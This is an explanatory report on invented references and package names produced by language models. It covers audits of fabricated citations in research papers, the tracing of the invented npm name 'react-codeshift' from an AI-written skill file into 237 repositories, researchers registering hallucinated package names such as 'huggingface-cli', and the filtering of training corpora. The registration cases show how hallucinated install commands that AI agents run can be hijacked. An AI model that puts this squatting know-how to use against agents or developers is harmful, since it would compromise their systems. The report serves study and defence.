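Thirteen of the 30 appeared to be entirely invented. The other 17 each combined a real title with at least some invented authors. An audit that compares only titles would accept all 17, so it could catch at most 13 of the 30 (43%). *GhostCite* compares only titles, which is one reason its count is probably too low.

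All 30 fabrications were in papers from 2025 and 2026, although the audit went back to 2021. At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium (SIGCSE TS), a computing education conference, fabrications rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026, while the number of affected papers rose from three to seven. If the two years had the same underlying rate and about the same number of papers, a split at least as uneven as three and seven would occur by chance about one time in three. The rise is more convincing because larger audits also show one.

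### Subtracting the errors that came before language models

Even a careful hand check can't distinguish a citation invented by a model from a human error. *GhostCite* reports that an average of 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024 had an invalid citation, and that the share rose to 1.61% in 2025. If the earlier average mostly reflects human error, more than half of the 2025 share would probably have occurred without AI.

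Zhao and colleagues (May 2026) allow for such errors by taking the share of references that went unmatched in each month after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and subtracting the share that went unmatched before it. They attribute the difference to language models. Their data cover 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (social science papers) and PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles).

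The program first searched two large databases by title and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that did not cite academic works and corrected garbled titles, which reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. A Google Scholar search matched some of the rest. The program still made mistakes, but the subtraction removes their effect if the error rate is steady.

Suppose 30 in every 10,000 references were unmatched before ChatGPT and 70 are unmatched now. The excess is 40, so the estimated rate of invented references is 0.4%. *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, describes the full calculation, which also gives each cited journal or conference its own baseline. Without those baselines, a shift towards citing obscure journals could look like a rise in invented references.

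| Collection | Estimated rate, August 2025 | Estimated invented references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate of 146,932 invented references for all of 2025 is much less exact than it looks. The data stop in August, so the researchers projected the remaining months by assuming exponential growth. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two-thirds of the August total, and they worked from a 10% sample of its papers.

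The method depends on a stable baseline. If databases became slower to index new papers, the unmatched share would rise even without AI. But arXiv subfields with more signs of AI writing had higher rates of invented references, with a correlation of 0.44, and the rise appeared under several matching rules. Both findings support the researchers' explanation that AI use caused the rise.

Extraction errors are a smaller threat here than in İlter's first audit. Zhao and colleagues extracted references from both the source files and the PDFs of 2,201 papers, and 94% of the references found in either appeared in both. The remaining 6% is far larger than the 0.39% they estimate for arXiv, so it could make a direct count of unmatched references unreliable. It affects a comparison over time much less, provided that extraction doesn't get worse.

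Topaz and colleagues audited PubMed Central and found at least one fabricated reference in one of every 458 papers from 2025, according to Badalova and Mayr's report of the study, which was published in *The Lancet*. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues, 0.27% of references at about 51 references per paper, implies one invented reference for every seven papers. The clustering of invented references in some papers can explain only part of this gap. Topaz and colleagues verified only references with a DOI or PubMed number, which many invented references may lack, and they confirmed cases individually instead of estimating an excess. Their count is probably far too low, but the size of the gap is a reason to treat the higher estimate with caution too.

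### What an excess rate can say about one reference

In the example above, 40 of the 70 unmatched references are invented, so one picked at random has a 57% chance of being invented. The method can't identify which 40 they are. Zhao and colleagues tested these probabilities by having students search for 100 unmatched references from each collection. The share that did not exist roughly agreed with the prediction, though a sample of 100 leaves a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points either way.

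A match doesn't prove that a reference is real either. The program accepts any title that is at least 90% similar to a real one and doesn't check the authors, so the false Self-Refine entry, with its invented authors, would narrowly pass. An editor or publisher therefore can't use this audit to accuse or clear an author, but can use it to see how well existing checks work overall.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent citations in manuscripts sent to arXiv passed moderation. Among 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv rejected, the rate of invented references had reached 2.2% by August 2025, several times the rate among accepted manuscripts. But arXiv's moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so they probably stopped many of these citations by rejecting weak manuscripts for other reasons.

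Journal editing and peer review did little better at removing invented references. The researchers took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references, checked the published versions, and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. The estimate covers only accepted papers, so it doesn't show how many manuscripts journals rejected because of bad references.

### A smaller correction for package names

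Churilov also had to correct an audit. In earlier versions of his paper, he compared the package names in models' answers with fixed lists from 2025, so packages registered later counted as inventions. He also treated import names as package names, even when the code was right.

The new version checks the live registries, and each model's rate of invented packages fell by about a fifth. Claude Haiku 4.5's count of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 mentions removed, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 belonged to packages that already existed, and 44 were names that no registry would accept. The other 12 were uncertain cases and a spelling variant.

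The number of names that all five models invented fell from 127 to 104. Churilov's stored data gave 139 names rather than the original 127. From those 139, he removed 26 that came only from correct import statements, five that belonged to existing packages, one extraction error and three that he could not settle.

His main conclusions held up and İlter's did not, largely because invented package names were much more common. When the true rate is about 4%, an extra error of one percentage point makes the measured rate a quarter too high. When the true rate is 0.14%, the same error makes the measured rate about eight times the true one.

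### Testing the checker

These corrections suggest a procedure for auditing thousands of courses.

1. Extract references from source files where possible, and compare the number extracted with the number in the document. This would have exposed the 16 papers from which İlter's first program got nothing.
2. Record "not found" and "not checked" as separate results, and save every response with its date.
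3. Run the same program on similar material from before late 2022 to measure its baseline.
4. Check a random sample of the flagged references by hand to estimate precision.
5. Plant known fabrications, including chimeric ones, to estimate recall.
6. Fix the definitions before looking at the results. Churilov wrote his plan before the first live check and logged 20 later changes, with reasons.

Planting fabrications takes less work than searching for missed ones, because finding none in 300 unflagged references would still not rule out a rate of 1%, seven times the rate in İlter's survey papers. But the program may catch simple planted fakes more easily than those a model would write.

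Checking flagged citations by hand would cost much more than running the program. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) scanned one conference's papers for about four cents each. At that price, a scan of 10,000 courses would cost about $400. In the *GhostCite* audit, the 16 people would have spent about an hour on each flagged citation if they had worked on nothing else for their month.

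### Are fabrications clustered or spread out?

The audits seem to disagree about whether fabrications are concentrated in a few papers. İlter found 13 fabrications, all in four of 50 papers, and Ansari's 100 cases came from 53 papers. Zhao and colleagues reject the idea that a few bad papers caused the rise. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched grew by only 0.1 points.

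In *GhostCite*, 89% of the affected papers had only one invalid citation, but invalid citations still clustered. If the 739 invalid citations had been scattered at random over the 56,381 papers, about five papers would have had two or more, whereas 68 did. A paper with one invalid citation had an 11% chance of having another, while a paper picked at random had only about a 1% chance of having any.

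How much clustering an audit finds also depends on its rules. Russinovich and colleagues report that about one in twenty papers at the 2025 NeurIPS and USENIX Security conferences had at least two references that were probably invented. That is three times the share of papers for which *GhostCite* reports at least one invalid citation across its eight conferences that year. Russinovich and colleagues count references with seriously wrong author lists, which a comparison of titles misses. They also used RefChecker, which is prone to false alarms, though they searched the web again for unresolved cases.

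### What to expect in less-checked training material

Zhao and colleagues argue that science is close to the best case because it has large indexes, strict citation habits and peer review. They expect invented references to be more common in fields without these. The 1.91% rate on SSRN and the 2.2% rate among rejected arXiv manuscripts fit that view. So does the *Lancet* audit's finding that review articles, which summarise other people's work as textbooks do, had a 57% higher fabrication rate than other papers (reported in The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*).

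But a lack of peer review can't be the whole explanation. Papers on bioRxiv have not been peer reviewed, and their estimated rate of 0.21% is slightly lower than that of the journal articles in PubMed Central. Peer review may make little difference, since journals leave most invented references in place.

Who writes the material may matter more. In all four collections, papers by one author or a small team cited nonexistent works at higher rates, and the authors who cited such works had published less before 2023. Many tutorials have a single author, who may never have compiled a reference list for a journal. But courses often cite well-known works, which models reproduce more accurately.

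If published courses resembled these research collections, about 0.2% to 2% of their academic references would be invented. A thousand courses with 40 references each would then contain 80 to 800 invented references. The true figure could lie outside this extrapolated range, particularly for courses whose references nobody checked. The estimate also excludes links and package names, for which there seems to be no comparable audit of published courses.

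## Tracing an invented reference through copies, indexes and web crawls

An audit estimates how many invented references a collection contains, but it doesn't show where they came from. To trace one to its origin, someone has to find its copies and sort them by date. This is easiest for package names in public code, because GitHub, a site where programmers share projects, keeps a dated history of every file.

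### From one commit to 237 repositories

The clearest trace so far is of the invented npm package name `react-codeshift`. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, describes finding it while collecting `npx` commands from documentation and code. `npx` runs a JavaScript tool, and offers to download it from npm if the computer doesn't already have it. More than 200 GitHub repositories (project folders) contained commands to run `react-codeshift`, but npm had no such package.

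He traced the name to a single commit, a saved set of changes, in a repository called wshobson/agents. On 17 October 2025, this commit added 47 AI-written skill files, apparently without human review. At least two of them contained this command:

`npx react-codeshift --transform=react-codeshift/transforms/rename-unsafe-lifecycles.js ./src`

The command is meant to update old code that uses React, a library for building web pages. Two real tools can do this together. `jscodeshift` applies an automatic edit to many files, and `react-codemod` supplies edits for React, including `rename-unsafe-lifecycles.js`. The model seems to have merged the two tools' names into the name of a package that never existed, and listed the real file as part of it.

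By 14 January 2026, the name was in 237 repositories. About 100 were forks (copies of a whole repository) with the file in its original place. One user had copied it into more than 30 of their own repositories. Other people had moved the file, translated it into Japanese, or replaced `npx` with `bunx`, which downloads from the same registry. Eriksen says all 237 go back to the same source and nearly all are direct forks. His breakdown covers only a little over half, so the exact share of forks is unclear.

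That day, Eriksen registered the name with a harmless package. It had about 74 downloads on the first day and between one and four on each of the next five. In his experience, mirrors and security scanners download a new package 60 to 100 times on the first day and then stop. He therefore attributes the 12 later downloads to AI agents following the skill files. That is plausible, but people following those instructions would produce the same numbers.

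The maintainer seems to have since corrected the original file. According to Tessl's *react-modernization*, a directory page for the skill, the skill's commands now run `jscodeshift` with edits from `react-codemod`'s own repository. But SkillsCat's *react-modernization*, a page in another public directory, shows a copy from a different repository that still has the invented name. One command in that copy installs `jscodeshift`, and the next runs `react-codeshift`.

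Corrections usually don't reach copies of skill files. *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) reconstructed 2.2 million cases of a GitHub repository acquiring a skill and found that 20.9% of copies followed a later edit of their source. If copies of this skill behave the same way, about four in five still contain the invented command. The study left out forks, so the figure may not hold for them.

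Seddik also checked the reconstructed dates and sources against 1,534 skill folders for which an installation program had recorded when and from where someone copied the skill. The reconstructed date was within a week of the recorded one in 94.6% of cases, but the reconstructed source was right in only 26.7%. The method selects whichever earlier repository shares the most skills with the new one, usually a large catalogue. File histories are therefore much better evidence of who had a file first than of who copied it from whom.

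### The same name without copying

Two people can also end up with the same invented name without either copying the other. All five models that Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) found that models from different families also independently invented identical skill names, and that some names recurred in up to 78% of repeated attempts.

Longer matches are better evidence of copying, but models can also produce some of them independently. Any model that merged the two React tools might also write the path to `rename-unsafe-lifecycles.js`, because `react-codemod` has a file of that name in a folder called `transforms`. A second command in the original skill is stronger evidence. It uses a file called `new-jsx-transform.js`, which is probably invented too, because the corrected version uses `update-react-imports.js`. The copy on SkillsCat contains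 both the invented package and this file name, and two models are less likely to have come up with both separately.

An unregistered package name doesn't prove that a model invented it, either. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes registering 128 names that appeared in `npx` commands but that nobody had claimed on npm. Many were the commands of real tools, such as `cucumber-js`, the command for the package `@cucumber/cucumber`. `npx cucumber-js` works for anyone who has already installed that package. For anyone else, `npx` looks for a package named `cucumber-js`, which didn't exist until Eriksen registered it.

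The number of copies is also a poor guide to how often anyone runs a command. One of these names, `openapi-generator-cli`, had 650 search results on GitHub and 3,994 downloads in a single week, while `react-codeshift` was in 237 repositories and had only a few downloads a day.

### An invented package in a company's instructions

The Python package name `huggingface-cli` is a harder case. Lanyado found it in March 2024 or earlier while testing which packages four models recommended (*Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*). He uploaded an empty package under that name, and another called `blabladsa123` to measure how many downloads came from scanners. In three months, `huggingface-cli` had more than 30,000 downloads that he considered genuine.

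Lanyado then searched GitHub and found that several large companies used or recommended the package in their repositories. One was Alibaba, whose researchers had put the install command in a project's README, the page that introduces a repository. A news report in the AI Incident Database identifies the project as GraphTranslator.

`huggingface-cli` is a real tool, but people install it with `pip install -U "huggingface_hub[cli]"`. Someone who knew the tool's name could easily have guessed the wrong install command without AI. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, a summary of the case, notes that the downloads could have come from generated code, bad advice on forums or users' own mistakes. It also gives a lower figure, more than 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024, and reports that GraphTranslator's instructions no longer include the package.

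Lanyado's account shows that models invented the name and that a company published it, but not that the company got it from a model. The README's history could narrow the possibilities by showing when the line first appeared. Anyone who tested the command before Lanyado uploaded the package would have seen an error. After the upload, the command would have run normally and installed an empty package, so the mistake would have been much easier to miss.

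### Ghost entries in scholarly indexes

Published papers have no commit history, so tracing an invented paper usually starts with a citation index. As Tay explains, an index collects papers, extracts their references, matches each reference to a record and counts the matches. Google Scholar's "[CITATION]" entries come from references that fail the matching step. Tay suspects Google Scholar creates one only after several papers cite the same work. An author who sees the entry and its citation count can then mistake the invented work for a real one.

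Two other large indexes, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, seem to show only references that they can match to a record. That stops invented works from getting their own entries, but if an invented title resembles a real one, loose matching may count the reference as a citation of the real paper. The real paper's citation count then goes up, and the invented title doesn't appear in the index.

The phantom paper's count of 43 citations reveals little about where they came from. Tay suggests four sources: people who found the Google Scholar entry, people who copied other papers' reference lists, models that found the reference on the web, and models that invented similar references which the index then merged. To separate these, someone would have to open the citing papers, sort them by date and compare the exact wording of each reference. Papers that share an unusual misspelling, for example,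 probably copied it. The dates may be unreliable, though, because the papers dated 2019 and 2021 come from very poor sources, and Tay isn't sure that they appeared in those years.

Zhao and colleagues measured how often papers cite works with ghost entries, meaning Google Scholar entries with no real publication behind them. The rate has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections they studied. Some of these works may be real but missing from the databases, though that alone wouldn't explain a sudden rise. The growth in ghost entries also weakens the study's method, which relies partly on Google Scholar's records.

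### How a page enters Common Crawl

Copies on GitHub and in indexes can mislead people and AI agents directly. To influence a later model, a copy has to enter its training data, and Common Crawl is one of the main routes. According to Common Crawl, a 2024 Mozilla Foundation report found that 64% of 47 language models used at least one filtered version of Common Crawl's data.

Common Crawl copies only a sample of the web. Sebastian Nagel, one of its engineers, told Hugo (2023) in the forum thread *Mixture of questions* that the crawler learns of new addresses from links on public pages and from sitemaps, which are lists that websites publish of their own pages. In a reply to Tristan (2022), in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, he said that the crawler's list of addresses has a limit for each site and drops any address that the crawler hasn't seen for 13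 months.

The number of pages sampled from each domain depends on its harmonic centrality, according to Nagel's answer to Allison (2024) in *URL seeds?*. Harmonic centrality measures how easily a web user could reach the domain by following links. A domain scores 1 for every other domain that links to it directly, 1/2 for every domain two links away, 1/3 for every domain three links away, and so on. A tutorial on a well-linked site is therefore more likely to be crawled than the same tutorial on a new personal site.

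Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the crawler captured 2.10 billion pages from 33.6 million domains in 17 days. That is an average of about 62 pages per domain. About 479 million of the addresses, or 23%, had not been in any earlier crawl. The November crawl was slightly larger, at 2.2 billion pages, according to Common Crawl.

GitHub has far more pages than the crawler could fetch, so any single crawl probably misses most of the 237 copies of `react-codeshift`. The crawler could also pick up the name from directory pages such as SkillsCat's. Developers can also build a corpus of code by downloading repositories directly from GitHub, which Common Crawl's sampling doesn't affect.

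### From the crawl to a model corpus

Crawled pages contain menus, adverts and formatting code, so developers first extract the text. The June crawl takes up about 91 terabytes compressed, and the extracted text about 6. An extraction program can also discard useful material, such as a block of code or a reading list that it mistakes for a menu. Any invented reference in that material is then lost, even though the rest of the page is kept.

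Developers then remove duplicates. Exact copies are easy to delete, but many pages differ only slightly, so developers often compare short sequences of words. Suppose a skill file has 1,000 words, and therefore 996 sequences of five words in a row. If someone changes `npx` to `bunx` in three places, at most 15 sequences change, and the two files still share at least 981 of their 1,011 distinct sequences, or 97%. A developer who keeps only one page from each group with more than, say, 80% in common would delete one of these files.

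Deduplication may therefore reduce a hundred forks of one skill file to a single document in the corpus. A tutorial that repeats the invented command but explains it in its own words would survive, because it shares almost no text sequences with the skill file, so ten independent tutorials could put more copies of an invented name into a corpus than a hundred forks. But if developers deduplicate each crawl separately, a page that appears in six crawls can enter the corpus six times.

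Finally, developers select which pages to keep, usually with filters for language and quality. Each of these steps can remove an invented reference, but none checks whether the cited work exists.

### How much of the crawl is AI text

If AI writes more of the web, more pages could contain invented references. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share has risen by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025.

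The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, the earliest from January 2019. They divided domains into six groups by PageRank, another measure of how well other sites link to a domain, and sampled each group separately to get enough pages from the small group of very central sites. They counted only the 58% of captured pages that had at least 500 characters of extracted text.

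One AI detector scored every page and another scored the English and bilingual ones. Both make mistakes, so the researchers corrected for them. They used crawls from before 2022, when AI text on the web was rare, to measure how often each detector wrongly flags human writing. They used collections of known AI text to measure how often it catches the real thing. The basic correction is:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

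On English-only pages, the main detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of those from before 2022 and caught about 72.5% of known AI text. If it flagged 25% of such pages today, the true share would be (25 − 4.5) ÷ (72.5 − 4.5), or about 30%. The correction matters even more on pages that mix English with another language. The detector flagged 28.5% of those from before 2022, so a rate of 25% today would suggest no AI text. The study's full model makes this kind of correction separately for different types of page and includes the uncertainty in the final estimate.

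| Pages | Estimated share with AI text, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Most central domains | 11.6% |
| Least central domains | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .edu | 6.1% |

The most central group includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and the least central group is mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The estimate for pages without English is the least certain, because the detector caught only 36% of the known AI text in other languages. The researchers think their method is more likely to understate the share of AI text than to overstate it.

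These figures count pages that a model helped write, not pages with invented references. They include pages that a person wrote and a model only polished, and most web pages cite nothing that a model could have invented. They also leave out any page that a person wrote entirely by hand, even if its author copied an invented reference from somewhere else. The study doesn't separate courses and tutorials from other pages. It does show that models now contribute to a large part of the material from which developers build corpora, so invented references have many more ways to enter those corpora than they had in 2022.

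### Searching for an exact string

Common Crawl's public index is searchable by web address but not by the words on a page. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data, has a version with one row for each captured page, which gives the site, the language, whether the download succeeded and where the stored copy is. Someone tracing `react-codeshift` could use it in three steps:

1. Search GitHub and the web for pages that contain the name, and list their addresses.
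2. Look up each address in every crawl since October 2025.
3. Open the stored copy and search it for the name, because the page may have changed since the crawl.

This finds only pages the searcher already knows about. To find the rest, the searcher would have to scan the extracted text of a whole crawl, which for June alone is about six terabytes compressed.

Some developers publish their corpora, and searching these is much faster. Infini-gram, a search engine for open corpora, uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of `react-codeshift` are therefore next to each other. To find the first one, the program looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats. This takes about 40 steps in a corpus with a trillion positions, and finding the last one takes another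 40. The distance between the two gives the number of copies.

The search is literal, so it misses a misspelled title or a name split across two lines. Trying several forms of a reference can help, such as the title alone, the title with the first author, and the identifier. OLMoTrace, a tool from the research institute Ai2, instead starts with an answer from one of Ai2's OLMo models and finds passages in that model's training data that match parts of the answer word for word.

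A hit proves that the string was in that corpus. The searcher still has to read the surrounding text, because the page may be a warning about the invented name, as Eriksen's article is. Showing that a model learned the name from the page requires tests on the model itself. Even when OLMoTrace finds an invented title in the training data, the model may have put the same words together independently.

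A corpus collected before 17 October 2025 can't contain copies of the skill file from wshobson/agents. If `react-codeshift` turned up in one anyway, the name would be older than the commit, and Eriksen's account of its origin would be wrong or incomplete. Finding no match would make his account a little more credible, but wouldn't establish whether later copies reached newer corpora. Most leading AI companies don't publish their corpora, so outsiders can't search for the name in the data behind the most widely used models.

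## Recording where text came from and filtering a model corpus

Developers who build a corpus can look for invented references and remove them before training. How well this works depends on what their filters check for and what the developers know about each page's provenance (where the text came from, who or what wrote it, and when).

### What a crawl records

A web crawl stores each page with its address and capture date. The text can't be newer than its capture date, so the date can expose an invented package name that has since become real. Eriksen registered `react-codeshift` on 14 January 2026. If a page captured in November 2025 includes a command to run it, that command can't refer to his package. A developer can flag the command by comparing the two dates, but would miss it by checking only whether the package exists now.

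A web page's capture date doesn't show when its text was written. A page captured this month may be ten years old, or its owner may have rewritten half of it last week. Version histories are more exact because they record the date of every change to a file. However, they mostly cover code and documentation in public repositories, and a file copied into a new repository usually starts a new history.

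A page's web address also doesn't show who wrote it. For example, github.com hosts both the skill file with the invented command and the documentation for the two real tools it confuses.

Developers can also lose this information while cleaning the data. When they delete near-duplicates, for example, they may keep a late copy and discard the original. Saving the earliest capture date from each group of duplicates would avoid this.

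### Signed records and watermarks

Addresses and dates don't show whether a model wrote a text, but the EU's AI Act now requires AI companies to mark generated text in a form that software can detect. According to the European Commission's web page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The page describes a voluntary code that helps companies comply, and lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among its signatories. The December deadline passed only days ago, so no published crawl can yet show how much marked text reaches the web.

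Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), who drafted the code, ask for both a digitally signed record and an invisible watermark on text in a format that can hold metadata, such as a PDF or an HTML page. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and very short text needs neither.

The code doesn't name a technology for the signed record, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, says only C2PA meets the criteria. C2PA is an open standard for recording where content came from. In *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, Encypher, a company that helped write the standard's rules for text, describes three ways to attach a record. Encypher says the invisible characters survive copying and pasting. The other entries in the last two columns below follow from where each method puts the record.

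| Method | Where the record goes | If someone copies a passage | If a developer extracts a web page's main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | In the page's hidden header, or at an address given there | Lost | Lost |
| Comment block | In a comment or header of a code or Markdown file | Lost, unless the passage includes the block | Lost if the web page hides the comment |
| Invisible characters | At the end of the text | Kept if the passage includes the end | Kept if the program preserves these characters |

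The third method uses Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. Unicode has 256 "variation selectors", invisible characters that normally set the form of the character before them. C2PA assigns one to each possible value of a byte, so a record of 1,000 bytes becomes 1,000 invisible characters. Constable and Hadley (2026) argue in *Embedded Metadata in "Plain" Text* that this breaks Unicode's rules. A developer who strips unusual characters from a corpus would delete the record without noticing.

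A watermark is more durable because it is in the choice of words. In one common design, a secret key marks half of the possible tokens as favoured at each step, and the model picks favoured tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. If 60% of the tokens in watermarked text are favoured, compared with 50% in ordinary text, a watermarked passage of 200 tokens has about 120 favoured tokens. Ordinary text reaches 120 by chance about once in 350 passages, so a scan using that threshold would wrongly flag nearly 3,000 of a million human passages. In passages of 1,000 tokens, the threshold would be 600, and ordinary text would reach it less than once in a billion passages.

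Short watermarked texts are harder to identify, and paraphrasing or translation can weaken a watermark. The code requires a watermark in plain text longer than 200 tokens but accepts that it may be less reliable in such text. It also lets companies restrict their detectors to verified experts. A corpus developer would need access to every company's detector, and signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together.

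The law also leaves gaps for technical material. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the European Commission's guidelines exempt source code, translations and short outputs from marking. Stephenson Harwood, another law firm, notes that they define source code broadly. An AI-written script that installs an invented package can therefore go unmarked. It is less clear whether a skill file counts as source code. AI-written summaries and substantial rewrites still need marking, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The Commission approved the text in July, but according to the cover note to its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the guidelines apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages.

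China's labelling rules, which took effect in September 2025, require visible labels on some AI-generated text and hidden labels in the metadata of generated files. Extracting the text from a file discards the metadata, so only a visible label in the main text can remain.

### Telling the model where a text came from

A developer can also keep doubtful pages in the corpus and label each document with its source. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this idea with small models and artificial biographies. One-eighth of the training text was useful biographies, each of which appeared 100 times. The rest was junk biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared once or not at all. The junk cut the useful knowledge that the models stored per parameter by a factor of up to 20.

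Allen-Zhu and Li then put the same special token at the start of every useful biography. The loss shrank to a factor of two, and it disappeared when each useful biography appeared 300 times in training. The models learned during training, without being told, that text after the token was worth storing. On the web, a site's name could play the same role.

The experiment differs from the problem of invented references in two ways. The junk contained random facts about unrelated people rather than false versions of the useful facts, and it accounted for seven-eighths of the text. Invented references are a tiny part of any real corpus, so they are unlikely to use up much of a model's capacity.

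In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models on real web text and put the site name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests. A standard model scored 55.7% after the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. The researchers trained each model only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

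Web addresses could also steer the finished model. Putting the address of a trivia site before common-sense questions raised the score on one test from 54.7% to 60.9%, while the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6%. A made-up address, factquizmaster.com, also improved some results. But scrambled addresses worked in training too, which suggests the main benefit comes from grouping documents by source.

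Other experiments gave conflicting results about which labels help. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on 100 billion, but quality scores and topic labels made no difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that finer-grained labels, including detailed quality scores, did speed up training. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial grammars and found an improvement only on tasks with long prompts. A request for further reading is usually short, so labels may help little with such requests.

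None of these experiments measured whether models invented fewer references. Labeling text by site name would also be too broad for github.com, because real documentation and invented commands would get the same label.

### Old pages and trusted sites

The simplest way to keep AI text out of a corpus is to use only pages captured before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The developer has to use the old captures rather than download the pages again, because the pages may have changed since.

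A date cut-off keeps citation errors that people made before language models existed, and it discards everything written about newer software. A model trained only on the remaining text would have no information about recent packages, and models already invent more names when prompts involve newer packages. The cut-off could therefore reduce the number of invented references in the corpus but increase the number in the model's answers.

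A list of trusted sites lets a developer include newer pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text is about as rare on .gov pages (5.8%) as on .edu pages. But the .edu share rose from 2.1% in early 2024 to 6.1% in August 2026, so a developer has to review the list regularly. Trusted publishers also make mistakes. Springer Nature published the machine learning textbook with unverifiable citations, and Alibaba researchers put an install command for a nonexistent package in their instructions. A short list would also exclude many personal sites and small projects, which may be the only places that document an obscure tool.

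### Detecting and removing AI text

AI-text detectors work from the writing itself. Some are trained on labelled examples of human and AI text. Others measure how predictable a text is to language models, because models tend to write predictable text.

Suppose a corpus has a million pages and 24% of them contain AI text, the share that Visokay and colleagues estimate for the web. Filtering with a detector that catches 90% of the AI pages and wrongly flags 2% of the human ones would remove 216,000 of the 240,000 AI pages and 15,200 of the 760,000 human pages. Of the 768,800 pages left, 24,000, or about 3%, would contain AI text.

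The 90% and 2% are assumptions, but they can be compared with the study's tests of two real detectors. Open Pangram, the main detector in the study, did worse than the assumed detector on both counts. Pangram 4, a commercial detector from the same company, flagged only two of 20,100 pages from before 2022. Open Pangram caught 72% of the AI texts in one test set. Pangram 4 missed 4% of those and 36% of the rest, so it must have caught about 87% overall.

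| Detector | AI pages removed | Human pages removed | AI share of remaining pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed (catches 90%, wrongly flags 2%) | 216,000 | 15,200 | 3.1% |
| Open Pangram, English rates (72.5%, 4.5%) | 174,000 | 34,200 | 8.3% |
| Pangram 4 (about 87%, 0.01%) | 208,800 | About 80 | 3.9% |

The last two rows are probably optimistic. The test texts came mostly from models of around 2023, and the web has many pages that a person wrote and a model only edited. Open Pangram raises false alarms far more often on pages that mix English with another language. Its false alarms also clustered on particular sites, probably because of those sites' page templates, so a filter could remove most of a good site. Pangram 4 is more accurate, but its developer charges by the word, which would be expensive for billions of pages.

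Human-written pages make up a larger share of what a detector removes when AI text is rare. From a million .edu pages, the assumed detector would remove 54,900 AI-written pages and 18,780 human-written ones, so about a quarter of the pages removed would be human-written.

It is also unclear how much a developer gains by removing AI text. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* describes a corpus built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. The researchers trained two small models on text from each snapshot, and several recent snapshots produced unusually good models. To see whether AI text might be the reason, they counted words and phrases that ChatGPT often used, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry". Their frequency was steady until early 2023 and then rose steeply. The researchers concluded that AI text did not seem to do drastic harm and might even help.

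This is weak evidence, because the phrases can't identify individual AI pages and the crawls differed in other ways. The test also dates from 2024, when AI text was much rarer. Its benchmarks measured general knowledge and reasoning, so a model could score well on them and still repeat invented references.

### Quality filters can favour AI text

In 2020, detectors of machine-written text could also be used to filter out low-quality pages. *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality* (2020) applied such detectors to half a billion pages and found that they identified poor machine translations, essay farms and pages written to attract search engines. Models now write fluent prose, which some quality filters may be more likely to keep.

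FineWeb-Edu, a widely used educational corpus, shows how these filters work. A large language model first scored a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Researchers trained a much smaller classifier to imitate those scores, ran it on all of FineWeb and kept pages that scored at least 3. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), this filtering reduced the corpus from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion.

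Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar ones on 100,000 web pages. They had a language model rewrite each page in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information, then scored both versions. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the average scores from the other two classifiers rose by slightly more. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and 7% of pages originally failed the filter but passed after the rewrite.

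Part of the bias seems to come from the model that supplied the scores. Human readers scored 100 of the pages an average of 0.77 points lower than a language model did, though the researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting. The experiment can't separate a preference for Wikipedia's style from a preference for a model's prose, because a model did all the rewriting.

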